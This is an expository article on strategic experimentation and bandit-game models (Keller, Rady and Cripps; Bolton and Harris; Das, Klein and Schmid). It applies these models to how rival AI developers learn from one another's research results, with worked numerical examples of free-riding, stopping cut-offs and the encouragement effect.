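# Strategic experimentation and learning from a rival's visible AI progress

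## How one developer's results inform another

Strategic experimentation is a subject in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It deals with several parties who face the same uncertain venture and can watch one another attempt it. Each party bears the cost of its own attempts, but all of them learn from the outcomes. Economists have applied the theory to drug trials, oil exploration and investment in new technology. It applies to artificial intelligence because a few companies spend large sums on lines of research that may never work, and each can see much of what the others achieve.

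In the simplest case, two developers are considering a new way of training AI models, and neither knows whether it works. If the first spends a year on it and succeeds, the second learns that the method works without having to try it. If the first gets no results after a year, the second still learns something, but less, because the method may not work or the first developer may have been unlucky. The failure is stronger evidence against the method if the first developer tried hard and if a workable method would usually produce results quickly.

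### The two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit is an imaginary slot machine with two levers, or arms. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In the version used here, the gambler knows what one arm pays on average but not what the other pays. Pulling the unknown arm may win money, and it also shows the gambler something about what that arm pays. Bergemann and Välimäki (2006), in *Bandit Problems*, describe the gambler's dilemma as a trade-off between exploration (trying the arms to find the best one) and exploitation (playing the arm that already looks best).

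Economic work on this problem goes back to Rothschild (1974), whose *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* models a monopolist that does not know the demand for its product and can learn about it only by trying out prices. Later work, such as *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, builds on this analogy between setting prices and playing a slot machine. Rothschild's seller learns alone, but in *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) give many players identical machines and let each learn from the others' pulls. Information then becomes a public good, which one player produces and all can use. Results in their model arrive as a continuous noisy stream, and the mathematics is hard.

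Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, replaced the stream with rare, unmistakable successes. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, call this version the "workhorse model" of the field. Each of N players has one unit of resource per unit of time and divides it between a safe option and a risky project. The safe option pays a known return, s. The project is either feasible for everyone or infeasible for everyone. An infeasible project never pays anything. A feasible one yields breakthroughs at random moments, at a constant average rate λ (lambda) for each unit of resource, and each breakthrough is worth h on average. A feasible project therefore returns g = λh per unit of time. Keller and colleagues assume that g is larger than s, so a player who knew the project was feasible would put everything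 into it. Experimentation means putting resources into the project before anyone knows whether it is feasible.

Because the rate is constant, a breakthrough on a feasible project doesn't become more likely the longer a developer has gone without one. With λ = 0.5 per developer-year, a lone developer waits two years for a breakthrough on average and has about a 39% chance of one in any given year, however many years have passed without one. The figure of 0.5 is illustrative, as nobody has measured λ for a real line of AI research.

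### What no news means

Each player starts with a prior belief, which is the probability it assigns to the project being feasible before any results come in. Its belief after seeing results is the posterior. Bayes' rule converts the prior into the posterior by weighting each possibility according to how likely it made the observed results.

For example, suppose that half of 1,000 projects are feasible and that one developer works on each project for a year at λ = 0.5. About 197 of the 500 feasible projects produce a breakthrough and 303 do not. None of the 500 infeasible projects produces one. If an observer sees no breakthrough from a project after a year, it must be one of the 803 without one, of which 303 are feasible. The observer's belief that the project is feasible therefore falls from 0.5 to 303/803, or about 0.38.

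The general formula comes from applying the same reasoning to a very short stretch of time, dt. Let p be the current belief and K the total resources that all players together are putting in. If the project is feasible, the chance of seeing no breakthrough during dt is 1 − Kλ dt. If it is infeasible, the chance is 1. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief after silence:

p + dp = p(1 − Kλ dt) / [1 − p + p(1 − Kλ dt)]

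Subtract p from both sides, drop the terms too small to matter, and what remains is the law of motion of beliefs:

dp = −Kλp(1 − p) dt

While no developer has a breakthrough, the probability they assign to the project being feasible gradually falls. If any developer has one, that probability rises immediately to 1, because an infeasible project cannot produce a breakthrough.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at one half, so a lack of success changes the beliefs of undecided players most and those of players who are nearly certain either way very little. The formula depends only on the total K, not on who is experimenting, so a year of a rival's failure lowers a player's belief exactly as much as a year of their own. With the same λ and prior as before, the belief falls as follows.

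| Years without a breakthrough | One developer trying | Two developers trying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Two developers in one year generate the same evidence as one developer in two years, because the odds, p/(1 − p), depend only on the total number of developer-years. After X developer-years with no visible progress, the odds equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(−λX), where e is about 2.718. If λ is 0.5 and the odds start even, they fall to 0.61 to 1 after one developer-year and 0.37 to 1 after two.

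On average, experimentation leaves the belief unchanged. If one developer tries for a year, there is a 20% chance that the belief jumps to 1 and an 80% chance that it falls to 0.38, and the weighted average is 0.5, where it began. Successes are rare but raise the belief sharply, and it falls gradually while there are none. Someone who follows a research race from outside should therefore expect to grow slowly more pessimistic most of the time, even about projects that will succeed.

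Silence lowers the belief that a project is good only because the news that could have arrived was good. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) compares this case with the opposite one, in which a bad project produces costly breakdowns at its own rate. If breakdowns in a bad project would come faster than breakthroughs in a good one, the belief rises with each month of silence. If the two rates are equal, silence doesn't change the belief. The same quiet year can therefore lower a developer's confidence that a method will ever work and raise its confidence that a deployed system is safe.

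### Strategies and equilibrium

The law of motion describes how players' beliefs change, but players must still choose how to act. A strategy is a plan that specifies a player's action after every sequence of events the player might observe. A set of strategies, one per player, is an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a Markov strategy, the action depends only on the current belief.

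"Experiment while the belief is above 0.2, then stop for good" is a Markov strategy with a cut-off belief of 0.2. Keller and colleagues distinguish the amount of experimentation, which is the total resources spent before stopping, from its intensity, which is the resources spent per unit of time. At λ = 0.5, the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after 2.8 developer-years without a success. That takes one developer two years and nine months, and four developers a little over eight months. The intensity is four times higher with four developers, but the amount is the same, and so is the risk of error. A feasible project has a one-in-four chance of yielding nothing in 2.8 developer-years, so players with this cut-off will abandon a quarter of the feasible projects they meet. Such mistakes occur even under the best possible strategy, for one player or for many. Where self-interested players set their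 cut-offs, and how intensely they experiment before reaching them, depend on the temptation to let others do the experimenting.

### What the parts could stand for in AI

The players are developers. A unit of resource might be a research team and the computing power it uses, and the payoff of the safe option is what that team would earn by improving products that already sell. The most natural risky project is to test whether a training method that looks promising in small trials keeps working with many times the computing power.

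One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a language model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of doing this, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). The methods levelled off at different levels of performance, and some that led with small amounts of compute fell behind with large amounts. The team then combined the best choices into one recipe and fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, which closely predicted performance up to 100,000. This is about as close as real research comes to a breakthrough in the sense used in the strategic experimentation model. The team, much of it at Meta, published the recipe, so any rival could learn the result without repeating the experiment.

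Finding out whether a method works is expensive when small trials mislead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it displaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They extrapolated that even an early transformer would have an advantage of roughly 350 times at a computing budget in line with the 2023 trend for notable models. This last figure should be treated with caution because the models they trained had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). But the growth in the transformer's advantage supports their conclusion that developers may struggle to recognise an important method before committing substantial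 computing power to it. A developer who wants to know whether a method is important therefore has to run a large trial or wait for another developer to run one.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more hopeful about small trials, provided they are well tuned. They trained small models under many different settings and looked for the regular improvement with size that researchers call a scaling law. They could not see the law when they tried 4 settings at each size, but it was accurate when they tried 256. In the terms of the bandit, a badly tuned trial has a λ close to zero. It would fail whether or not the method works, so its failure should not change anyone's belief about the method. A developer who hears that a rival tried an idea and dropped it can therefore learn little without knowing how well the rival tried. If careful small trials do become reliable,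 developers will have less to gain from watching each other's large ones.

### What the model leaves out

The bandit model has a single yes-or-no question and a known λ. The answers to real research questions come in degrees. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, for example, a change in numerical precision alone raised the ceiling on the share of test problems solved from 52% to 61%. Developers also do not know how hard a problem is. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a lone researcher who can try many approaches, each valid or flawed, on a problem that may be easy or hard. A failure could then mean either that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. The best policy sometimes returns to abandoned approaches, which never happens when the difficulty is known.

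Suppose that in the running example a feasible project has a λ of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, so that the average is still 0.5. After four developer-years of silence, the belief that the project is feasible falls to 0.26, compared with 0.12 if λ were known to be 0.5. It falls less because silence makes the lower λ more likely, and silence is only weak evidence against feasibility when λ is low. Inference is also more complicated if rivals take different approaches. In Wu's model, the approaches share only the difficulty of the problem, so a failure with one is evidence against another only to the extent that it suggests the problem is hard.

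The players also begin with the same prior, but real developers do not, and shared evidence does not quickly bring their beliefs together. Two developer-years with no news of success lower an optimist's belief from 0.8 to 0.60 and a sceptic's from 0.2 to 0.08. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, yet the optimist may reasonably continue while the sceptic quits.

In the basic model, every player sees all actions and results. Renault and colleagues note that most of the literature assumes this even though outcomes are often private in practice, as they often are in AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may keep its algorithmic advances from spreading, or make advances that work only with its own combination of models and hardware. The second possibility undermines the premise that a project is feasible for all or for none. Keller and colleagues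 also give every player the same abilities, so a breakthrough in their model shows that the project is feasible for everyone and reveals nothing about the player who made it, who was only lucky to be first. Observers of a real advance, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek's 2025 models, have to work out how much of it reflects what the technology allows and how much reflects what that developer can do.

The last simplification is that the basic model leaves out commercial rivalry. One player's success takes nothing from the others, and a rival's actions affect a player's payoff only through what they reveal. Commercial AI rarely works this way. In the AI race modeled in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm's profit falls as its rival's technology advances, and in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories compete for a commercial prize that depends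 on when each of them arrives. Leaving rivalry out is unrealistic, but it isolates the effect of information. A player in the basic model therefore hopes for a competitor's breakthrough and would prefer that the competitor pay for the work behind it.

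## Why developers wait for others to experiment

In the basic model, a developer learns as much from a rival's year of failure as from its own, and it spends nothing on the rival's work. Keller and colleagues found that self-interested players in that position work too slowly on a doubtful project and then give up on it sooner than would be best for the group.

Suppose that a developer earns s = 1 a year from its safe option and would earn g = 3 a year, on average, from a feasible project, in units of, say, $100 million. As before, breakthroughs on a feasible project arrive at a rate of λ = 0.5 per developer-year, and everyone starts with a belief of 0.5. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which developers mark down future income. With r = 0.1, an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. The formulas depend on r only through the ratio μ = r/λ, which is 0.2 here. This ratio is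 low when developers are patient or when feasible projects produce breakthroughs quickly.

### What a year of experimentation costs and what it buys

A developer that puts everything into the project gives up the safe return s and expects gp, where p is its belief that the project works. The opportunity cost of experimenting is therefore s − gp. At a belief of 0.5 this is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the project beats the safe option on immediate returns alone. This remains true until the belief falls to s/g, or one third. Below that, each further year returns less on average than the safe option (0.4 less at a belief of 0.2), and the only reason to continue is the chance of learning that the project works.

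Keller and colleagues write the expected benefit of learning as

b = λp[g − u − (1 − p)u′] / r

Here u is the average yearly payoff the player expects from its current position, and u′ is the rate at which that payoff rises with the belief. The chance of a breakthrough per year is λp, and g − u is the increase in yearly income it would bring. The last term subtracts what the player loses when no breakthrough comes and its belief falls. Dividing by r converts a yearly gain into its value today.

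For a player about to give up, u equals s and u′ is zero, so the benefit reduces to λp(g − s)/r. In the example, success would bring an extra 2 a year for ever, worth 20 today. A lone developer stops when the benefit no longer covers the cost:

λp(g − s)/r = s − gp

Solving for p gives the one-player cut-off:

p∗(1) = μs / [(μ + 1)(g − s) + μs]

In the example, this is 0.2/2.6 = 1/13, or about 0.077. At that belief, a year of experimentation costs 0.77 and gives a 3.8% chance of gaining 20, which is also worth 0.77. A lone developer that has no success reaches a belief of one third after 1.4 years and 1/13 after 5.0 years. For the 3.6 years in between, it experiments at a loss to gain information.

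### How long a team would persist

Now suppose that N developers act as a team and care about their total earnings. A breakthrough by one of them raises the income of all, so the benefit of a year of experimentation is N times as large, while the cost is the same. The stopping condition becomes Nλp(g − s)/r = s − gp, which gives the cooperative cut-off:

p∗(N) = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

The cut-off is 1/23 (0.043) for two developers and 1/53 (0.019) for five. The team puts no resources into the project below the cut-off and all of them above it, because if the information is worth the resources, it is better to have it soon.

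With a lower cut-off, the team abandons fewer feasible projects. A feasible project yields nothing in X developer-years with probability e^(−λX). When the odds start even, this probability equals the odds at which the developers stop. A belief of 1/13 means odds of 1 to 12, so a lone developer abandons one feasible project in 12. Two cooperating developers abandon one in 22, and five abandon one in 52. Larger teams put more work into infeasible projects, with two developers using 6.2 developer-years and five using 7.9, compared with 5.0 for one. But they stop sooner because they work in parallel, two after 3.1 years and five after 1.6.

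### Why self-interested developers stop earlier

A self-interested developer counts only its own benefit. At a belief of 1/23, a year of experimentation costs 0.87 and is worth 0.43 to each of two developers. Acting as a team, they would break even, but neither developer would experiment alone.

Keller and colleagues first look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all players follow the same Markov strategy. They find exactly one, and in it experimentation ends at the one-player cut-off, 1/13, however many players there are. At the lowest belief at which anyone still experiments, a failed experiment means nobody will experiment again. The player running it therefore can't expect to learn from later experiments by others, so it faces the same choice as a lone developer and will not continue below 1/13. The players also can't all stop for good above 1/13, because a player who expected no more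 experiments from the others would then do better to continue alone.

The loss from stopping early therefore grows with the number of developers. A team of 100 would miss about one feasible project in 1,000, while 100 self-interested developers miss one in 12, just as one developer would. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) found that the stopping point is the same even if a mediator helps the players coordinate. In this model, one breakthrough proves that the project is feasible, so a player gains nothing from others' experiments after its own success, and there is no encouragement effect.

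Developers free-ride only on projects that look like poor bets in the short run. While the belief is above s/g, the project pays better right away than the safe option, and every player works on it at full effort whatever the others do. A bigger prize lowers this threshold, so fewer projects invite free-riding. If a feasible project returned 11 a year instead of 3, nobody would hold back until the belief had fallen below 1/11. The one-player cut-off would be 1/61, so self-interested developers would miss only one feasible project in 60. Developers who think the prize is enormous therefore have little reason to wait, even in a model where a rival's success does them no harm.

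### How effort falls before it stops

Developers also lose by working slowly. In the symmetric equilibrium, they split their resources between the project and the safe option for a wide range of beliefs.

When other players are already experimenting, a developer can expect to hear the answer without working for it. Keller and colleagues show that a player's best response depends on how far its expected payoff, u, exceeds the safe return. If the others are putting in K units of resources, the player should work at full effort when u − s is greater than K(s − gp) and not at all when it is smaller. It is willing to divide its effort only when the two are equal. In a symmetric equilibrium, K is N − 1 times the share k that each player commits, so

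k = (u − s) / [(N − 1)(s − gp)]

At a belief of 0.2, u is 1.144 and the opportunity cost is 0.4, so (u − s) divided by the cost is 0.36. Each developer's rivals must therefore commit a total of 0.36 units. If they committed more, the developer would stop and wait for their results, and if they committed less, it would work full time. With two developers, each commits 36% of its resources. With five, each developer has four rivals who together supply the 0.36, so each commits 9%.

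Total effort at this belief is therefore 0.72 units with two developers and 0.45 with five, whereas a single developer with no rivals would put in a full unit. At higher beliefs, adding developers can increase the total. Two developers work at full effort until the belief falls to about 0.25, and five until it falls to about 0.30, so five generate information much faster early on. Once the belief falls below about 0.27, five developers together do less than two.

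The following table, calculated from the formulas of Keller and colleagues, shows how long the belief takes to fall from 0.5 to various levels if no breakthrough occurs.

| Developers | Years to 0.20 | Years to 0.15 | Years to 0.10 | Years until they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Two, self-interested | 1.6 | 3.4 | 17 | never quite stop |
| Five, self-interested | 1.4 | 4.3 | 26 | never quite stop |
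| Two, cooperating | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Five, cooperating | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

At a belief of 0.10, each of two self-interested developers commits only about 1% of its resources. Effort shrinks as the belief falls toward 1/13, so, as Hörner and Skrzypacz point out, the belief never reaches that point. The two developers neither pursue the project seriously nor drop it, whereas a lone developer would have succeeded or given up within five years.

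Even so, each developer is better off with a rival than without one, since it can always ignore the rival and act as it would have alone. Starting from a belief of 0.5, a lone developer can expect an average payoff of 1.75 a year, with later years discounted. With two developers, each can expect 1.79 if they are self-interested and 1.83 if they cooperate, so free-riding loses them about half of what they could have gained from each other. With five developers, the figures are 1.81 and 1.91, and free-riding loses them nearly two-thirds of the possible gain.

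Most of this loss comes from delay. If two developers worked at full effort until the belief reached 1/13 and then stopped, each could expect a payoff of 1.825, within 0.01 of the cooperative payoff. In this example, developers who share a doubtful project lose less by abandoning it too early than by leaving it half-staffed for years.

### Pioneers and free-riders

Besides the symmetric equilibrium, Keller and colleagues studied equilibria in which each player, at any moment, puts either all its resources into the project or none. When the players hold certain beliefs about the project, one experiments alone as a pioneer while the other free-rides.

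In the most unequal equilibrium for two developers, A and B, both start at full effort. If neither has a breakthrough, the running example proceeds as follows.

| Belief | A | B | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.254 | works | works | 1.1 years |
| 0.254 to 0.232 | works | waits | 3 months |
| 0.232 to 0.077 | waits | works | 2.6 years |
| below 0.077 | stopped | stopped | |

Keller and colleagues prove that equally able players cannot each have a single cut-off in equilibrium. This rules out a simpler pattern without B's three-month wait, in which A stops at some belief and B continues alone down to 1/13.

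Free-riding raises A's expected payoff above B's. At a belief of 0.232, A expects 1.30 a year, while B expects 1.19 because it faces a long stretch of experimenting alone. A's gain over the safe return comes entirely from the information B produces, so a unit of experimentation is worth 0.30 to A, which equals the opportunity cost. At any higher belief, experimentation is worth more and its opportunity cost is lower, so A wants to experiment whether or not B does. But once A is experimenting, B can get the same amount of information without doing so, and another unit is worth only 0.19 to B. B therefore waits until the belief is high enough for both to experiment. Since B experiments at high beliefs, waits at slightly lower ones and experiments again at still lower ones, its strategy has no single cut-off.

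At a belief of 0.2, with B working and A waiting, B expects 1.135 a year, the same as it would with no rival. A, the free-rider, expects 1.24, more than the 1.21 each would get from cooperating, so it would turn down an offer to form a team on equal terms.

The developers can also swap roles many times while the belief is between the point at which both work and the one-player cut-off. If the number of swaps is finite, one of them has to run the last experiment, and that developer stops when the belief reaches 1/13. The amount of experimentation is therefore the same in all these equilibria, and so is the one-in-12 chance of missing a feasible project. The speed differs, because a developer that expects to take its turn free-riding later has better prospects and is therefore willing to work alongside its rival at lower beliefs.

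In the running example this gain in speed is small. Sharing the burden as evenly as possible keeps both developers working until their belief falls to about 0.244 instead of 0.254, and saves about three weeks in a search of almost four years. The gain over the symmetric equilibrium is larger. While the developers take turns, one of them is always working at full effort, so they finish in under four years instead of letting the project drift for decades. Subjects also took turns when Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the model in *Bandits in the lab*.

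Keller and colleagues found one way for players to go below 1/13. If the players alternate infinitely often, in ever shorter turns, nobody has a last turn. Each player does its small share of the experimenting because the next player will start only when the belief has fallen far enough. Two developers could carry on like this almost to 1/23, the cooperative cut-off, though still more slowly than a team would. The result depends on treating time as continuous. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, call such equilibria "continuous-time quirks" because they have no counterpart when players can change course only at fixed intervals, however short. Real developers change their research budgets only at intervals, so the one-player cut-off is the better guide to when self-interested developers stop.

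### Whether threats can keep everyone working

The developers in all these equilibria use Markov strategies, so one that does less than its share faces no retaliation. Real companies remember what their rivals did, and Hörner and colleagues asked how much that memory could help.

Strategies can depend on the whole history of play. Every player works at full effort, and if one slackens, the others punish it by experimenting less. The slacker briefly saves effort but loses information it would have received from the others. When players can revise their choices often enough, this threat can keep them all at full effort almost until the belief reaches 1/13.

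Threatening to stop work can't get developers to experiment further when a single breakthrough settles the question. Near the stopping point, a developer that cuts back loses little if the others carry out the threat, because without a success everyone is about to stop anyway. If a breakthrough does arrive, everyone knows that the project is feasible and adopts it, so there is nothing left to withhold. The threat therefore doesn't deter a developer from cutting back in either case, and the developer again compares its own cost with its own benefit.

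In the running example, two developers who sustain full effort in this way stop after 2.5 years and obtain about nine-tenths of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with half in the symmetric equilibrium. The early stopping found by Keller and colleagues is therefore more robust than the slow work, which follows partly from their assumption that players ignore the past. But the better outcome requires each developer to see how hard the others are working and to expect punishment if it slackens. The mathematics shows that such an arrangement can be stable, but not that rivals will reach it.

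### Developers of unequal ability

When the players are identical, the model does not determine which of them will be the pioneer. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) gave one of two players a better research technology, which produces breakthroughs on a feasible project at a higher rate. Each breakthrough is worth the same to either player, so the stronger player also earns more from a feasible project.

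In every Markov equilibrium, the stronger player is the last to stop experimenting, and it stops at its one-player cut-off. This cut-off is lower than the weaker player's because the stronger player learns more from a year of work and has more to gain from a success. If the gap in ability is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player has a single cut-off, and the weaker player stops first and free-rides while the stronger one continues. This equilibrium is impossible for identical players because the pioneer would want to rest as soon as the free-rider was willing to work. A strong pioneer gains less by resting, because its rival's slower work is a poor substitute for its own.

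In the running example, their condition implies that the roles become fixed once the weaker developer makes breakthroughs only about 6% less often than the stronger one. With a smaller gap, there is still a range of beliefs at which the stronger developer rests while the weaker one works.

A large gap between developers can keep the weaker one from experimenting at the start. Suppose it makes breakthroughs half as often as the stronger developer, at a rate of 0.25 a year, and would therefore earn 1.5 a year from a feasible project. On its own, it would experiment until its belief that the project is feasible fell to 0.36. Alongside the stronger developer, it experiments only when its belief is above about 0.59. At the starting belief of 0.5, it therefore waits while the stronger developer searches for up to five years, because it can learn from that search without running its own experiments.

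Only some of this waiting is wasteful. In an example from Das and colleagues that uses different numbers, the weaker player makes breakthroughs at nine-tenths of the stronger player's rate. It stops working when its belief falls to 0.49, while a planner maximising the players' total payoff would keep it working until 0.41. The planner would also stop the weaker player before the stronger one, but not as early.

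Das and colleagues show that, whenever the equilibrium with two cut-offs exists, it gives the players a higher total payoff than any other Markov equilibrium, including those in which they take turns. Swapping roles more often can only speed up the search when the developers are identical. When one is stronger, each swap replaces a year of its work with a year of the weaker developer's, so sharing the work more fairly may delay the answer. In some turn-taking equilibria, the weaker developer even experiments when it is so pessimistic that it would have quit if alone, because it expects the stronger one to take over if it fails.

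Fixed roles also appear when the players differ only in how fast they learn, or only in how much they would earn from a feasible project, provided the difference is large enough. Das and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern in oil exploration, but do not test it there. They expect a small local company to wait for a multinational to strike oil, and to do so more often in developing countries, where the gap in drilling technology is probably wider.

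For AI, the result suggests that a smaller developer that follows a larger one's methods may be making the best use of limited resources. If it doesn't pursue a line of research, that is weak evidence about whether it thinks the research will succeed. But waiting is far less attractive if only the first developer to succeed can profit.

### Developers with more to lose

Developers can also differ in what they earn without the new project. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, study two players whose safe options pay different amounts. An equilibrium with a single cut-off for each player again exists only if the difference is large enough. In that equilibrium, the player with the higher safe return experiments less. They suggest this explains why innovations often come from start-ups rather than established market leaders.

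In the running example, suppose an established company earns 2 a year from its existing products and a start-up earns 1 from its safe option. Both would earn 3 from a feasible project and make breakthroughs at the same rate. On its own, the start-up would experiment until its belief that the project is feasible fell to 0.077. The established company on its own would stop at 0.25, because it gives up more income each year it experiments and would gain less from success.

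The company has even less incentive to experiment when its rival is the start-up. At a belief of 0.5, committing its resources to the new project would cost the company 0.5 a year. If the start-up is already working at full effort, a further unit of experimentation is worth only about 0.40 to the company. The company therefore waits, although it would have started at once if there were no start-up to watch. The start-up does all the experimenting, and if it succeeds, the company switches to the new project too.

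The company in this example is as capable as the start-up and as optimistic about the project. If it experiments, it loses the income that its researchers and computers would otherwise produce, but only while they are working on the project. The model leaves out the possibility that the new product will take customers from the company's existing one, which might make an established company slower to pursue a technology or quicker to defend itself against it. In the model, the company also gets the full benefit of the discovery as soon as the start-up succeeds. A market leader that expected to need two years to catch up, or to find its customers gone by then, would have less reason to wait.

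## When one success does not settle the question

In the model of Keller and colleagues, one breakthrough proves that a project is feasible. Real research results are rarely so clear, since a method that performs best in small trials may do worse than others in large ones. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) let an infeasible project produce successes too, but less often than a feasible one. Then a rival's future work can become a reason to continue, and a threat to stop working can be more effective.

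### How far a success moves the belief

Let λ₁ be the rate of successes on a feasible project and λ₀ the lower rate on an infeasible one. Suppose λ₁ is 0.5 per developer-year, as before, and λ₀ is 0.1. If one developer works on each of 1,000 projects and half are feasible, the feasible projects initially produce successes at a rate of 250 a year and the infeasible ones at a rate of 50. Five of every six early successes therefore come from feasible projects, so a developer that began with a belief of 0.5 that its project was feasible should raise it to 5/6, or about 0.83, after one early success.

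For any belief p, Bayes' rule gives the new belief after a success as

j(p) = λ₁p / [λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)]

This is the same as multiplying the odds by λ₁/λ₀, which is 5 here. The result depends heavily on where the belief started.

| Belief before | After one success | After two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The number of developers at work affects how fast the belief falls while no success is seen, but it does not appear in this formula. A success raises the belief by the same amount however many developers were trying.

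Silence is weaker evidence than it was in the earlier model, because feasible and infeasible projects now differ less in how often they produce news. Each developer-year of silence multiplies the odds of feasibility by e^(−0.4) instead of e^(−0.5). One success offsets about four developer-years of silence.

To continue the running example, let each success be worth 6. A feasible project still returns 3 a year, an infeasible one returns 0.6, and the safe option returns 1. The project beats the safe option on immediate returns whenever the belief exceeds 1/6. Keller and Rady find that a team of N developers should stop at

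p∗(N) = ν(s − λ₀h) / [(ν + 1)(λ₁h − s) + ν(s − λ₀h)]

where h is the value of a success and ν (nu) is the positive solution of

r/N + λ₀ − ν(λ₁ − λ₀) = λ₀(λ₀/λ₁)^ν

If λ₀ is zero, this formula reduces to the cut-off in the earlier model. In the example, it gives 0.050 for a lone developer and 0.031 for a team of two. The lone developer gives up after a little over seven years of unbroken silence, compared with five in the earlier model, where an infeasible project produced nothing. It persists longer because it learns less from silence and because even an infeasible project now brings in some income.

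### The encouragement effect

Bolton and Harris noticed what they called the encouragement effect: a player can experiment more today because other players may experiment in the future. A good result now would lead the others to experiment sooner, and the player would learn from them sooner. In Bolton and Harris's model, results are noisy, and each new one moves everyone's belief slightly up or down.

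The effect occurs only if a developer's experiment makes others more likely to experiment later, and their later experiments are worth something to that developer. Suppose that everyone has nearly given up on a training method. One developer might run another trial, hoping that a promising result will lead rivals to put researchers and computers back on the problem. That developer could then use what they find.

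A conclusive breakthrough would also lead the other developers to resume experimenting, but, as Keller and colleagues point out, the developer that made it would have nothing left to learn from their work. An inconclusive success leaves the developer unsure, so more evidence is still valuable.

The encouragement effect also depends on impatience. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, Keller and Rady (2020) study players who do not discount the future and who receive a little free information from outside, such as published patents or journal articles. These players will eventually learn the truth whatever they do. They still free-ride, but the encouragement effect disappears.

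The running example shows how encouragement works when developers do discount future payoffs. At a belief of 0.050, a year of experimentation costs a developer 0.28 in lost income and has a 12% chance of producing a success. For a lone developer, a success would raise the belief to 0.21 and the expected payoff from 1 to 1.23 a year. That gain is worth 2.3 today, so a 12% chance of it is worth 0.28. This equals the lost income, so the developer is indifferent between continuing and stopping.

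If a rival has also stopped, a success would bring both developers back to the project at full effort, because at a belief of 0.21 the project beats the safe option on immediate returns. They would learn from each other, which would make the expected payoff after a success 1.26 instead of 1.23. A year's chance of a success is then worth 0.31, which exceeds the cost. So if both developers planned to stop at 0.050, one of them would do better to continue.

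Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov equilibrium of their model, at least one player experiments at some beliefs below the one-player cut-off. Bolton and Harris had shown this only for the symmetric equilibrium of their own model.

### Why free-riding remains

In the running example, encouragement has very little effect on when developers stop. A lone developer stops at a belief of 0.050. In the symmetric equilibrium, two developers stop at 0.048 and five at 0.046, while teams of two and five would continue to 0.031 and 0.015. A developer that keeps the project going still bears the whole cost of its experiment, and the rival's extra help after a success raises its payoff by only about 0.03 a year.

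Effort also falls sharply well above the belief at which the developers would stop. As with conclusive breakthroughs, they never quite reach that belief. At a belief of 0.08, a lone developer would work on the project full time, but each of two self-interested developers commits 11% of its resources, and each of five commits 3%. Five developers together therefore do less than a sixth of what one would do alone.

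Keller and Rady find that adding players strengthens both the encouragement effect and the temptation to free-ride. In Bolton and Harris's model, the temptation to free-ride outweighs the encouragement effect. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, notes Bolton and Harris's finding that each player's effort falls towards zero as the number of players grows, once the project looks worse than the safe option in the short run.

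The encouragement effect makes it easier for developers to gain by taking turns. With conclusive breakthroughs, the developer that runs the last experiments bears their full cost and stops at the same belief as in the symmetric equilibrium, so near the end it would have been better off sharing the work. With inconclusive successes, the last developer stands to gain more from a success. Keller and Rady show that if developers swap roles often enough, all of them, including the last to experiment, do better than in the symmetric equilibrium.

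Li shows that encouragement can be much stronger when discoveries build on one another. The models discussed so far have one project, and players can learn at most whether it works. In Li's model, players extend a line of possible technologies step by step. Each new technology's quality is close to its neighbour's but varies at random, and everyone can use the best one found so far. A player earns nothing while exploring.

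Players become less willing to explore as the gap widens between the best technology so far and the latest one they have tried, but a run of good results can get all of them exploring again. No player free-rides all the time in equilibrium. If exploration stopped altogether, a player who had never explored would gain by restarting it, because a success would lead the others to join in.

In a large group, encouragement outweighs free-riding if the players are patient enough and cooperation has what Li calls increasing returns, meaning that the gains from exploring together keep growing as more players join. The range of technologies they eventually discover then grows without limit as the group gets larger, although they still explore too slowly.

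Much AI research resembles Li's setting more than a single yes-or-no project, because one method is often the starting point for the next. But Li assumes that discoveries are public goods, so the model fits open-source software or academic research, two of Li's examples, better than companies that keep their best methods secret.

### How a threat to stop can sustain more work

The players above respond only to the current belief. If they could also threaten to punish anyone who slackens, they could restore full effort when breakthroughs are conclusive, but they still would not experiment below the belief at which a lone player would stop. Hörner and colleagues show that when news is inconclusive, such threats can sustain experimentation below that cut-off.

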